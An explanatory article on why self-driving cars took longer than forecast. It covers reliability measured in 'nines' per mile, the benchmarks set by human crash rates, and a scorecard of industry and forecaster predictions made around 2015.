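# Is the step from 99.9 to 99.99 percent reliability in self-driving harder than the steps before it, and why did forecasters misjudge it?

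## What does "99.9 percent reliable" mean for a car that drives itself?

In a self-driving car, a computer monitors the road through cameras and other sensors, predicts what the traffic around it will do, and steers, brakes and accelerates accordingly. Google had such cars on public roads from 2009. By 2015 prototypes drove well almost all of the time, and many engineers, executives and analysts expected driverless cars to be common by about 2020. They were not, and in late 2026 driverless taxis run only in a limited set of cities. Much of the work in the years between went into preventing failures so rare that a passenger on an ordinary trip would be very unlikely to encounter one.

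Whether the step from 99.9 to 99.99 percent is harder than the steps before it depends on what the percentage counts. People often explain the delay in self-driving cars by saying that the car was 99.9 percent of the way there and that the next step turned out to be harder, but they seldom say what they are counting.

### Counting in nines

Engineers call each tenfold cut in the failure rate a "nine" of reliability. A system that works 99 percent of the time has two nines, one that works 99.9 percent of the time has three, and 99.99 percent makes four. For a failure probability $p$, the formula is

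$$\text{nines} = -\log_{10} p$$

so a failure probability of 0.001 gives exactly three nines, and 0.002 gives 2.7. The logarithm corrects an illusion of the percentage scale. Going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent looks like a gain of 0.09 points, next to the 9 points between 90 and 99, yet each of these steps removes nine out of every ten remaining failures.

A probability of failure also needs a unit, and *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, uses the mile. If $F$ is the chance of a failure in any given mile, reliability is $R = 1 - F$. A car with 99.9 percent reliability per mile fails once every 1,000 miles on average, and one with 99.99 percent fails once every 10,000. These are only averages, and the first car still has a 37 percent chance ($0.999^{1000}$) of driving 1,000 miles without a failure.

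The same car's reliability depends on the unit of measurement: if it is $R$ per mile, it is $R^n$ over $n$ miles. A car that is 99.9 percent reliable per mile therefore completes 99.0 percent of ten-mile trips without failure and, at 25 miles per hour, 97.5 percent of hours. That is three nines per mile, two per trip, and 1.6 per hour. As long as failures are rare, switching to a unit $n$ times longer removes about $\log_{10} n$ nines for any car. Each additional nine therefore requires the same tenfold cut in the failure rate in every unit, but the unit changes how many nines the car already has and so how many steps remain.

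This arithmetic assumes that every mile carries the same chance of failure, independent of the other miles. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) use the same assumption in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, but warn that it may not hold, because developers keep changing the software during testing and road conditions vary and depend on one another. A car might be 99.9999 percent reliable on a dry motorway and 99 percent reliable at a busy junction in the rain. Its average reliability would then depend as much on where it is used as on how well it drives.

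### Which failure?

The kind of failure matters even more than the unit, and it depends on who is supposed to be driving. The engineering body SAE International defines levels of automation. At Level 2, driver assistance, the system steers and brakes while a human remains responsible. At Level 3, a human must take over on request. A Level 4 car is driverless within set limits, so nobody on board is responsible for the driving there. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a human can. The limits on a Level 4 car make up its operating domain: the places, roads, speeds and weather in which it may run. *Order to Adopt*, the text of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 rules, calls this the "operational design domain" and includes time of day among the possible restrictions.

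Before a company removes the human driver, it tests the car with a safety driver, who sits in the driver's seat, watches the system, and takes over when needed. A disengagement occurs when either the system or the safety driver turns off automated driving because of a fault or for safety. For years, California required companies to report disengagements under a rule titled *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, and the counts became a popular way to compare developers.

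A car's disengagement rate doesn't determine its crash rate, because some disengagements are more dangerous than others. Suppose a car disengages with probability $d$ per mile, and a share $q$ of those disengagements would have ended in an injury crash if the safety driver had done nothing. Ignoring crashes with no disengagement before them, the car on its own would have an injury crash with probability $d \times q$ per mile. Because the probabilities multiply, the nines add. A car with three nines on disengagements has six nines on injury crashes if one in 1,000 disengagements would have ended in an injury crash, but only four if one in ten would have. The injury crash rate is a hundred times higher in the second case, even though the reported disengagement rate is the same.

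Kalra and Paddock describe how developers try to estimate $q$ by working out afterwards what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over. The raw count of disengagements doesn't include this information. Zhao and colleagues say it is wrong, and potentially dangerous, to treat disengagements per mile as an indicator of safety. One of their reasons is that the measure rewards companies for reducing disengagements rather than danger. Another is that safety drivers may come to trust an improving system, pay less attention, and miss takeovers they should have made.

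In 2026 the California DMV reached a similar view and dropped disengagement reports because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, they gave no "meaningful safety insights". The old rule included precautionary and routine interventions. Under the new rule, a company reports a takeover only when the safety driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. The DMV made the change after lobbying by stakeholders who called the old reports burdensome, which is some reason for caution. However, Zhao and colleagues, who are university researchers, made their criticism before the change.

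The 2026 rules also define "vehicle immobilization", which applies only to cars running driverless, with or without passengers. A driverless car in trouble is supposed to bring itself to a stable stop. If it stops in a live traffic lane and a person has to come and move it, some observers will call that a failure and others will say the safety system worked. A company's cars can have many nines of reliability for avoiding crashes but few for getting passengers to their destination.

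### How reliable are human drivers?

Self-driving cars are usually compared with human drivers. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists 6,180,241 police-reported crashes over 3,294 billion miles of driving. Of these crashes, 1,676,700 caused injuries but no deaths, and 36,297 were fatal. Dividing miles by crashes puts human drivers on the same scale as self-driving cars. The last column of the table assumes about 10,650 miles a year, the average for a registered US vehicle according to NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*.

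| Reliability per mile | Nines | One failure every | In the life of an average car, one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 100 miles | 3 days |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 miles | 5 weeks |
| 99.99% | 4 | 10,000 miles | 11 months |
| 99.999% | 5 | 100,000 miles | 9 years |
| *Human drivers, police-reported crash* | 5.7 | 533,000 miles | 50 years |
| 99.9999% | 6 | 1 million miles | 94 years |
| *Human drivers, injury crash* | 6.3 | 1.96 million miles | 184 years |
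| 99.99999% | 7 | 10 million miles | 940 years |
| *Human drivers, fatal crash* | 7.96 | 91 million miles | 8,500 years |
| 99.999999% | 8 | 100 million miles | 9,400 years |

If reliability is measured per mile, going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent takes a car from one failure every five weeks to one every eleven months. If "failure" means a crash, both cars are far too dangerous, since even the better one crashes about 50 times as often as people do. If it means that a safety driver touched the wheel, the better car might already be good.

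The most often quoted death rate is Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 per 100 million miles for 2013, which is 99.9999989 percent reliability per mile, or nearly eight nines. The rate rose to 1.38 in 2021 and has fallen since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) puts it at 1.10 for 2025, the latest full year. The agency's estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), though rates are usually lower early in the year.

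Deaths are well counted, but many lesser crashes go unreported, so the number of nines that human drivers get for "any crash" depends on whether the count includes them. The National Safety Council does include them, and its total for 2024 is 13.1 million crashes, more than twice the police figure. That is one every 250,000 miles, or 5.4 nines. Kalra and Paddock made a similar correction for 2013, which roughly doubled the official rate from 190 crashes per 100 million miles to 382. A driverless taxi company may log every scraped bumper, so comparing its record with police reports alone would make human drivers look safer than they are.

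Because most crashes involve more than one vehicle, the crash rate per vehicle is higher than the rate at which crashes occur. The injury crashes of 2024 involved about 3.07 million drivers, so a given car was in one every 1.07 million miles, while the country as a whole had one every 1.96 million miles driven. This difference may be why *The March of Nines*, Kevin Kelly's blog essay for lay readers in The Technium, gives human drivers a rate of about one injury collision per million miles. A count of every crash that a driverless fleet was involved in should be compared with the per-vehicle rate, since the national rate makes the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

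The benchmark also depends on the place, the type of vehicle and which human drivers are used for comparison. In NHTSA's estimates for the first quarter of 2026, Minnesota had 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles and Mississippi had 1.60. In 2024, passenger cars had 1.05 occupant deaths per 100 million miles travelled, compared with 0.63 for light trucks (the class that includes SUVs and pickups) and 28 for motorcycles. Crashes involving a drunk driver accounted for 0.36 of the 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles that year, and some people will want a machine to match the sober driver rather than the average one. Kalra and Paddock chose the national average because they had in mind a car that could drive anywhere. They note that other kinds of automation need other benchmarks, and a taxi that stays within one city is one of those kinds.

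Most of these choices make a difference of less than one nine. The gap between Minnesota and Mississippi is about half a nine, and leaving out drunk driving changes the figure by less than a fifth. The choices matter a good deal in judging whether a particular fleet is safer than people, but they hardly affect how far a prototype at three nines had to go. If its failures were of the same kind, it was nearly three nines short of the human rate for police-reported crashes and nearly five short for deaths.

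### Decisions instead of miles

Machine learning researchers usually measure accuracy per item, such as the share of images a model labels correctly. Measuring driving this way requires dividing each mile into decisions, roughly 100 by one estimate. Human driving causes about one death per 100 million miles, or one fatal decision in 10 billion, which is ten nines of reliability. At 100 decisions per mile, 99.9 percent reliability per mile equals 99.999 percent per decision. A system that got only 99.9 percent of its decisions right would make a mistake every ten miles.

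The figure of 100 decisions per mile is arbitrary. At 25 miles per hour it means one decision every 1.4 seconds, which is plausible for a person driving in town. A computer that corrects its steering ten times a second makes 1,440 decisions over the same mile, and would need eleven nines of reliability per decision to kill people no more often than the human driver does. The decisions also aren't separate. Someone who looks at a phone for three seconds has made one mistake or several, depending on how mistakes are counted.

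A larger problem is that the estimate counts only fatal decisions as errors. People misjudge gaps and drift out of their lanes far more often than once in 10 billion decisions, but usually without harm, because the road has margins and other drivers make room. Every wrong label, by contrast, lowers an image classifier's score. The gap between the human's ten nines and the classifier's three therefore doesn't measure the difference in their skill. The estimate does support the weaker claim that accuracy which looks excellent on a test set can be very poor for a system that makes a hundred decisions a mile.

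### Harder in effort, in data or in calendar time?

"Harder", like "reliable", can mean several things. It can mean that each tenfold cut in failures takes more money and engineering work than the last. Kelly repeats workplace folklore that every nine takes as much effort as the one before, but that claim needs to be checked against evidence. "Harder" can also mean that a developer must drive more miles to find the remaining failures and confirm that they are gone, or that the step takes more calendar time.

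Only the data requirement follows from arithmetic. Kalra and Paddock give the number of failure-free miles $n$ that it takes to show a reliability $R$ with confidence $C$:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a car's failure rate is below $F$ per mile takes roughly $3/F$ miles without a failure. That is about 3,000 miles for 99.9 percent reliability per mile, 30,000 for 99.99 percent and 3 million for 99.9999 percent. Each additional nine requires ten times as many miles, regardless of the engineers' skill. Developers also have to drive farther to find faults to study, because a car that fails every 1,000 miles would fail only once every million miles if it became a thousand times more reliable.

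But more miles need not take more months. Kalra and Paddock imagine a fleet of 100 test cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour, which together cover 2,500 miles an hour. That fleet would confirm four nines in twelve hours and six nines in 50 days. A company that multiplies its fleet by ten for every nine spends the same time on each. Similarly, a nine that takes more effort need not take longer if budgets grow or if a new method does in a year what the old one could not do at all.

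The forecasts of 2015 were about dates. To predict a date from a prototype that drove well almost all of the time, a forecaster needed to estimate how many nines of reliability were left and how long each would take. The number of nines left depended on the unit and the kind of failure the forecaster had in mind.

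## What did people predict around 2015, and what had happened by the dates they named?

Around 2015, forecasters used "self-driving car" for at least three products. The easiest was driver assistance, the next was a driverless taxi limited to part of a city, and the hardest was a car that drives itself on any road. Each product needs a different level of reliability, so a forecaster could be right about one and wrong about another in the same year.

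The industry's forecasts did very badly. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) lists 20 predictions that senior executives had made by March 2017. Eighteen named a year no later than 2025, and by his count none of those had come true by the end of 2025. But Brooks is a sceptic who reads promises strictly, and his total treats a car that nobody ever built the same as a service that opened a few years late. The table covers the best-known forecasts individually, including the cautious ones.

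| Said | Who | Forecast | Product | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2013 | Morgan Stanley | Cars with "complete autonomous capability" reach the market | Any road | 2018–2022 | Failed |
| 2014 | Travis Kalanick, Uber | A "multi-decade transition" to driverless cars | Taxis | 2035 | Open |
| Mar 2015 | Chris Urmson, Google | Self-driving technology on the market; his son needs no licence | Any road, by implication | Late 2019 to 2020 | Narrow: driverless taxis near Phoenix |
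| 2015 | Wang Jing, Baidu | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers | Private cars | 2020 | Failed |
| 2015 or 2016 | Mark Fields, Ford | A Ford with no pedals or steering wheel | Limited area | 2021 | Failed for Ford; another company did it in 2025 |
| Dec 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | "Complete autonomy", safer than a person | Any road | End of 2017 | Failed |
| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars | Taxis | 2021 | Failed |
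| 2016 | Business Insider | 10 million self-driving cars on the road | Mixed | 2020 | Failed for fully autonomous cars |
| 2016 | Carlos Ghosn, Renault-Nissan | Autonomous city driving, then driverless cars | Any city | 2020, then 2025 | Narrow: driverless taxis in some cities by 2025 |
| 2017 | Honda | A Level 3 car on sale | Human takes over on request | 2020 | Three months late |
| 2017 | McKinsey | Level 4 cars, at first in mapped areas only | Limited area | About 2022 | Right |
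| Jan 2018 | Rodney Brooks | Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | Limited area | Not before 2025 | Right |
| Jan 2018 | Rodney Brooks | Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city | Limited area | Not before 2032 | About eight years too late, though he disputes it |
| Apr 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | Taxis | 2020 | Failed |

### Promises that failed outright

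The investment bank Morgan Stanley published its forecast on 6 November 2013, after its analysts had brainstormed with car executives and interviewed futurists. They concluded that the technology already existed and needed only incremental research, according to *Morgan Stanley predicts autonomous vehicles on the road by 2020* (2013). They expected the obstacles to be infrastructure, liability and reluctant customers. Gardner Business Media's *Forecast* says the bank expected the first fully autonomous cars between 2018 and 2022, and thought they would take roughly 20 more years to replace the rest of the world's fleet. A 2019 timeline by the news site Quartz says the bank expected full market penetration by 2026, which is much bolder. Both accounts agree on when the bank expected the first cars to arrive, and that prediction was wrong.

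The bank's later forecasts were less ambitious. In 2018 its analyst Adam Jonas showed slides in which the first autonomous fleets had 100 cars, driving below 25 miles per hour within one square mile. That forecast soon looked too modest. More recently, Morgan Stanley's *AI Is Coming to Your Steering Wheel* forecast that vehicles with "partial to full automation" would rise from 8 percent in 2024 to 28 percent by 2030 in developed markets. Partial automation includes driver assistance, so this forecast could come true even if the number of driverless cars did not increase.

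Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made the most explicit promise of a car that could drive itself on any road. On 21 December 2015 he told the magazine Fortune that Tesla would have complete autonomy "in approximately two years". According to *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015), he said the car would work on any road in any weather and would be less likely than a person to have an accident. He expected regulators to take another year to approve it, and five or more in some places. Fifteen months earlier he had said full autonomy would take five or six years, so his target had moved from about 2020 to the end of 2017.

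Musk knew about rare failures when he said this. In the same interview he called demonstrations easy and production software hard, and he mocked a rival's 2,000 lines of code as no match for "the 8 billion corner cases of earth". In April 2017 he said that making a car work 99.9 percent of the time wasn't the real trick, because nobody should fall asleep in a car that crashes one time in a thousand. He still expected drivers to be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years.

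Two years later Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020. Brooks (2020) recounts that he and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed on Twitter to eat every Tesla robotaxi on the road at the end of that year, and there were none. Every year from 2019 to 2023, Musk said full self-driving would come that year or the next. Tesla began paid robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat to intervene. Users of the prediction site Manifold had bet on whether Tesla would give 10,000 rides with no human backup by the end of 2025, and the question, *Will Tesla have driverless ride-hailing in the US by end of year?* (2025), resolved to No. The system Tesla sells to private owners is still driver assistance.

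Two other forecasts missed by a wide margin. In 2015 Wang Jing, who ran self-driving work at the Chinese search company Baidu, said the company would be selling driverless cars to consumers by 2020. In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that most of its rides would be in fully autonomous cars within five years. In 2021 Gizmodo listed both among the failed forecasts. Quartz notes that Lyft had moved its target to 2029 in the papers for its 2019 stock market listing.

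The third was Business Insider's forecast of 10 million self-driving cars by 2020, which news stories repeated for years. Gizmodo points out that the outlet had said not all of them would be fully autonomous. If cars with driver assistance count, 10 million may not have been far off. But Business Insider also expected cars that could handle every situation on a journey without human help to appear in 2019. Hagerty's *Self-driving cars seem further away than ever* (2020) reported that no such cars were on the market. It also cited a forecast that a quarter of American cars, more than 65 million, would be fully autonomous by 2030. That date hasn't passed, but driverless fleets in the US still totaled only a few thousand cars in 2025.

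### Promises that came true late, or only in a few places

Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, told the TED conference in March 2015 that his eldest son, then 11, was four and a half years away from a driving test. His team was determined that the boy would never have to take it, according to the BBC's *TED 2015* (2015). Urmson stated this as a goal and gave no probability of reaching it. Google repeated the goal that July in *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015). 9to5Google reported from the TED talk that the team was working to bring the technology to market by 2020.

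The two versions had different outcomes. Urmson's son reached the age for a learner's permit before driverless cars had made one unnecessary, and Urmson told Self Driving Cars 360 that "none of us really understood just how hard this problem was". But Google's project, renamed Waymo in 2016, had launched a commercial driverless service in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, by 2020.

Waymo introduced driverless rides in stages. In 2018 it began charging for rides in Arizona, with safety drivers. During 2019 it started carrying some passengers in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, with nobody at the wheel. Brooks refused at the time to call this a driverless taxi service, for several reasons. Only people Waymo had approved could use it, and it had just 1,500 riders a month. Staff also monitored every ride remotely, the cars didn't run in the rain, and Waymo forbade riders to talk about anything that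 went wrong. In October 2020 Waymo opened its driverless rides there to the general public.

Ford's promise was narrower than Musk's. Its chief executive, Mark Fields, said that by 2021 Ford would have a car with "no gas pedal, no steering wheel", in which the passenger would never have to take control "in a predefined area". Quartz dates the statement to 2015, but Ford announced the plan in August 2016. In 2019 Fields's successor, Jim Hackett, admitted that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles". Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?* reports that Bryan Salesky, who ran Ford's self-driving partner Argo AI, said the car would work only in a specific part of a city and would have a limited top speed. Ford's promise had already been restricted to one area, but Ford still didn't deliver the car, and Argo closed in 2022. In September 2025, four years after Ford's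 target date, Amazon-owned Zoox opened a service in Las Vegas with vehicles much like the one Fields described, without steering wheels or pedals.

The predictions of Carlos Ghosn, who ran Renault-Nissan, are harder to score. In 2016 he expected an autonomous car for city conditions in 2020 and "probably 2025 for the driverless car". Neither went on sale as a car that buyers could use in any city. The second prediction was roughly right if it meant driverless taxis in some places, since Waymo had them in five US cities by the end of 2025.

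Forecasts of systems that rely on a human were the most accurate. The consultancy BCG wrote that features such as single-lane highway driving would reach consumers from mid-2015 or early 2016, and Tesla released its Autopilot in October 2015. Honda said in 2017 that it would have a Level 3 car by 2020, but its Legend went on sale in March 2021.

### The cautious forecasts

Some well-placed people gave much later dates. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, told worried drivers in 2014 that the change to self-driving cars would take decades: "Let's take a breath and I'll see you in the year 2035." He had a reason to play down the threat, since Uber needed those drivers. His forecast has held up so far, though 2035 is still nine years away.

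Gill Pratt, head of the Toyota Research Institute, said in 2017 that nobody in the car or computer industries was close to Level 5, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere. Brooks wrote at the start of 2026 that no company claims to have reached it. The consultancy McKinsey made a more precise forecast in 2017. It said that Level 4 cars would probably appear within five years, in particular places and for particular uses, but that validating them might take years because they had to handle a great many uncommon situations. Gizmodo called this forecast "remarkably prescient", and events since 2021 have further supported it.

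Steven Shladover, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, has worked on vehicle automation since the 1970s. In 2016 he wrote that cars able to drive themselves in every situation wouldn't arrive until 2075, which is too far off to check. In a 2021 Scientific American article, *'Self-Driving' Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype*, he predicted that anything close to nationwide deployment would take decades. For the 2020s he expected some automated trucking on quiet rural highways and some small-package delivery, and he allowed that driverless ride-hailing "could become available on a limited basis as well". He was right that almost every developer would need remote human support. He was less accurate about which services were most likely, since ride-hailing has gone further than he suggested.

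Brooks's predictions are the easiest to check, because he published a dated list on 1 January 2018 and promised to score it every year until 2050. Most entries are of the form "no earlier than" a given year. He gave 2022 for the first driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and restricted hours (his recent tables have 2021), 2025 for such services in 10 major cities, and 2028 for 50 of the 100 biggest. In mid-2026 he updated the list in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026). He scored the 50-city prediction as correct 18 months before its date, because Waymo planned to go from five cities to ten during 2026 and he saw no way for it to reach 50 in the following year.

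Brooks's worst miss is the taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a restricted part of a major city, which he put no earlier than 2032. At the start of 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". People were using it in 2024, eight years before his date. He doesn't count it because Waymo's remote staff sometimes tell the cars what to do, and because the cars choose their own stopping places and rarely drop him at his door. The objection about stopping places fits the wording of his prediction. The one about remote staff is weaker, since the prediction doesn't mention them and he agreed in 2026 to count services with remote staff towards his 50 cities.

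The form of his predictions also inflates his score. A "no earlier than" forecast can fail only if the event comes too soon, so it remains correct if the event never happens. Brooks gets credit for saying that freeways would have no driverless-only lanes before 2021, and they still have none. One of his few predictions with a latest date is that some major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031. He now says this prediction is "in grave danger" because almost no city has considered such a ban. Brooks concludes that he was slightly too optimistic overall.

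### Bets, forecasting tournaments and prediction sites

Executives publicly give dates without probabilities, and they have products to sell. Forecasting sites and bets avoid both problems, but their questions have to be very clear.

In November 2017, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked whether Waymo would launch a driverless service open to the public before July 2018. It closed the question on 13 March 2018 with the answer "Yes" (Good Judgment, 2018). But Brooks wrote on 1 January 2019 that every such service still had safety drivers on board or took only a few pre-approved passengers. They reached opposite conclusions about the same period because they understood "driverless" and "open to the public" differently.

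*Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (zavaindar, 2015) opened ten days after Musk's interview on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's probabilities. The crowd gave such cars a 35 percent chance by 2018, a deadline close to Musk's, and the question resolved to No. Another Metaculus question, *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed*, tracked the SAE levels separately. It recorded Level 4 as commercially available in October 2020 and Level 3 in April 2021, so a car that needs no human in a limited area came to market before one that hands control back to its driver. In early 2025, the median forecast for Level 5 was June 2030, with a quarter of the probability after July 2037.

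Two other questions show how slowly the service area grew. Barnett (2020), in *Longbets series*, asked whether driverless cars would be commercially available in Las Vegas by 27 May 2024. They weren't, but Zoox opened there less than sixteen months later. Metaculus' *will an ordinary person be able to take a self-driving taxi* (2022) was about a trip from Oakland to San Francisco at rush hour on 1 January 2024, and the answer was also No. Both pages show the crowd's forecast at 1 percent, which deserves little credit because the questions stayed open until the deadline or the day before, when the answer was already clear.

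Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-documented bets. Early in 2016 he bet at even odds that the public would be able to use self-driving ride-hailing in 10 US cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets, because nearly everyone he asked disagreed with him. He lost them all. In *Self driving car bets* (2023), he names Phoenix in 2022 as the first city that might have met the standard. He had put the probability of winning at 60 percent in April 2016 and below 50 percent by 2018. Looking back, he thought 30 to 40 percent would have been reasonable on the evidence he had in 2016, and 10 percent would have been about as bad an estimate as 60.

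Christiano's account suggests that optimism was not universal. The three people he knew who worked on self-driving cars called even odds on his bet crazy. He suggests that the appearance of wild optimism came from company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. Shladover, by contrast, writes that in 2016 virtually every major car and technology company was predicting widespread deployment by 2020. Both accounts can be right, since companies' announcements may differ from what their engineers say in private. But three engineers are a small sample, and Christiano was recalling conversations from seven years earlier.

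In the comments under his 2023 essay, Christiano gave a new median estimate of about two and a half years until the public could hail a self-driving car in 10 of the 50 largest US cities. That meant the beginning of 2026, when Waymo and Zoox together served six. If Waymo kept to its plan for 2026, his estimate was again too early, by a year or less.

### The swing to pessimism

Forecasts became more pessimistic between 2018 and 2020. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver killed a pedestrian. *Inside Cruise's Bumpy Ride* (Efrati, 2018) cited a person with direct knowledge of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, who said that wide use in major cities was probably a decade away. Daimler's head had said in 2014 that fully autonomous cars could be ready by 2025, but by November 2019 his successor was announcing a "reality check". Volkswagen's head of autonomous driving compared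 the problem to going to Mars. Business Insider, which had forecast 10 million cars, ran a story in 2020 saying that total autonomy could be decades away.

Some of these statements were as wrong as the optimistic ones. In late 2019 Autocar wrote that robotaxis might be 10 to 20 years away for anyone outside Phoenix. Less than three years later, in June 2022, Cruise won approval to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. The service was limited, and regulators held the cars to 30 miles per hour when a Fortune (2023) reporter rode in one in April 2023. On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed both Cruise and Waymo to carry paying passengers throughout the city, and a troubled first weekend followed (Oreskovic, 2023, *Autonomous cars are free to roll in San Francisco*).

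Hagerty's article from early 2020 contains another wrong prediction. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said that driverless delivery trucks were likely to come before driverless cars because the US was short of truck drivers. But Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public that year, while Aurora, the company Urmson co-founded after leaving Google, began regular driverless truck runs in Texas only in 2025. Krafcik also doubted that a car would ever drive itself in all weathers, and he has not yet been proved wrong.

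Confidence in self-driving cars reached another low at the end of 2023. In October a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise car then dragged her along the road. Brooks writes that Cruise was not entirely forthcoming about the incident. General Motors suspended the service and then disbanded it in December 2024. In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as "ultimately validated" after the authorities had ordered robotaxis off San Francisco's streets. But the order applied only to Cruise, and Waymo kept running. One estimate put Waymo's San Francisco fleet at about 800 cars by August 2025. The article also quoted Brooks's warning that another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, might be just around the corner, but none followed.

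The pessimists did better on private cars and on the country as a whole. In 2022 Mike Ramsey, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that people would eventually be able to buy autonomous vehicles, "but we're going to be old". Nothing has contradicted him so far. The Cruise insider gave a decade for wide use in major cities, which runs until 2028 and looks plausible. For access across the US, the median forecasts in September 2025 were October 2028 for 5 percent of the population and May 2034 for 20 percent, on a Metaculus question listed beneath one by the user isinlorcasens (2020). Only 12 people had answered it.

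## Why does a perfect demonstration say so little about driving without a human?

By 2015 engineers had been giving impressive demonstrations of automated cars for more than half a century. *History of self-driving cars* on Kris Yotam's wiki reports that in June 1960 the electronics company RCA let reporters "drive" automatically controlled cars at its laboratory in Princeton, New Jersey, and that a commercial version was due by 1975. Later demonstrations were far better, but they still showed almost nothing about whether a car could drive without a human.

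### Good drives between 1986 and 2015

Carnegie Mellon University built its first self-driving van, Navlab 1, in 1986. According to Guide Auto Web's *The First Autonomous Cars*, the van covered only short distances, at no more than 32 km/h, and took a few more years to become fully functional. Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, describes a neural network that learned from two miles of highway and then drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles per hour. A typical four-minute training run included few passing cars, if any, and the network could drive erratically when one appeared in a test. Pomerleau's remedy was to model rare scenes and add them to the training data, which works for scenes that someone has anticipated.

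In July 1995 Pomerleau and a doctoral student, Todd Jochem, took a minivan from Pittsburgh to San Diego on a trip called No Hands Across America. The van steered itself for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2 percent (Crowe, 2015, *Back to the Future*), but the researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *No Hands Across America!*. The common claim that the van drove itself 98 percent of the way is therefore an overstatement, and so is Roos's description, in a history for History.com, of more than 98 percent of the drive as "fully autonomous."

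The share of the distance that the system steered also doesn't show how often it failed. The researchers steered for 52 miles, mostly because of new asphalt without lane markings, low sun or shadows, judging by the examples in Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). If each takeover lasted a tenth of a mile, the system failed 520 times, or once every 5.5 miles. If each lasted five miles, it failed about ten times, or once every 270 miles.

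Twenty years later the percentage had hardly changed. Durbin (2015) reported in *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip* that a car from the parts supplier Delphi had driven itself 99 percent of the time between San Francisco and New York. It had radar, cameras and laser sensors, and it could handle bridges and traffic circles, so it was a much better machine than the minivan. Accounts of the remaining 1 percent differ. Fox Business' *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip with almost no hands* describes two interventions, one in a construction zone and one when the car wouldn't move into a busy left lane. According to a Wired story quoted by Press2ToContinue in *A Robo-Car Just Drove Across the Country*, the human took over whenever the car left the highway for city streets. If Wired was right, the 99 percent excludes most of the hard driving by design.

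A German trip in November 1995 produced a more useful number, the distance between interruptions. Ernst Dickmanns's team sent a car named VaMP more than 1,600 kilometres from Munich to Odense in Denmark, and it controlled its speed as well as its steering. According to *A.3.8 Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, the longest stretch without an interruption was about 160 kilometres (100 miles), so the average was no longer than that. The safety driver decided when to change lanes, because the car had no view to the rear, and watched for distant obstacles at top speed. The team's main conclusion was that the next car should be able to detect its own errors at every stage, from finding features in an image to deciding what to do.

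In the 2000s the US military's research agency, DARPA, held races for cars with nobody on board. A Stanford team led by Sebastian Thrun won $2 million in 2005 with a car that crossed 132 miles of desert, according to wc.engineering's *Self-Driving Cars*, and Carnegie Mellon won the Urban Challenge in 2007. These cars drove without a safety driver, but not in ordinary traffic.

Google started in 2009 with about a dozen engineers, a Prius, off-the-shelf sensors and a PC, according to the University of Michigan's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses “prescience and patience”* (2025). The team's two early goals were to drive 100,000 miles in total and to complete ten routes of about 100 miles each without a human taking over. According to Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, a machine-written summary of a talk Dolgov gave in 2026, the team drove 100,000 miles across ten routes without intervention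 in about a year and a half, but this probably conflates the two goals. Several years later, Zhao and colleagues put the median distance to the next disengagement of a Waymo test car at only 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

According to Summify, Dolgov also said in the talk that a working demonstration is at best 1 percent of the work. That is plausible as a share of effort. A dozen engineers spent a year and a half on the demonstration, or 18 person-years, which would make the whole job 1,800 person-years. A company with 1,000 engineers could do that much work in less than two years. He can't have meant calendar time, because a year and a half is about a tenth of the 15 years he counts from the demonstration to a large service. Dolgov has a reason to play down demonstrations, because competitors far behind Waymo can now give good ones.

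In March 2026 Dolgov explained on the podcast Cheeky Pint how easy good demonstrations have become. A developer can take an existing model that handles images and text and retrain it to produce a path for the car instead of words. Dolgov said the result will drive "pretty darn well" in normal conditions and may be good enough for driver assistance, but is "orders of magnitude away" from what a driverless car needs. In 2010 a good ride at least showed that a team was among the best in the world, which it no longer does.

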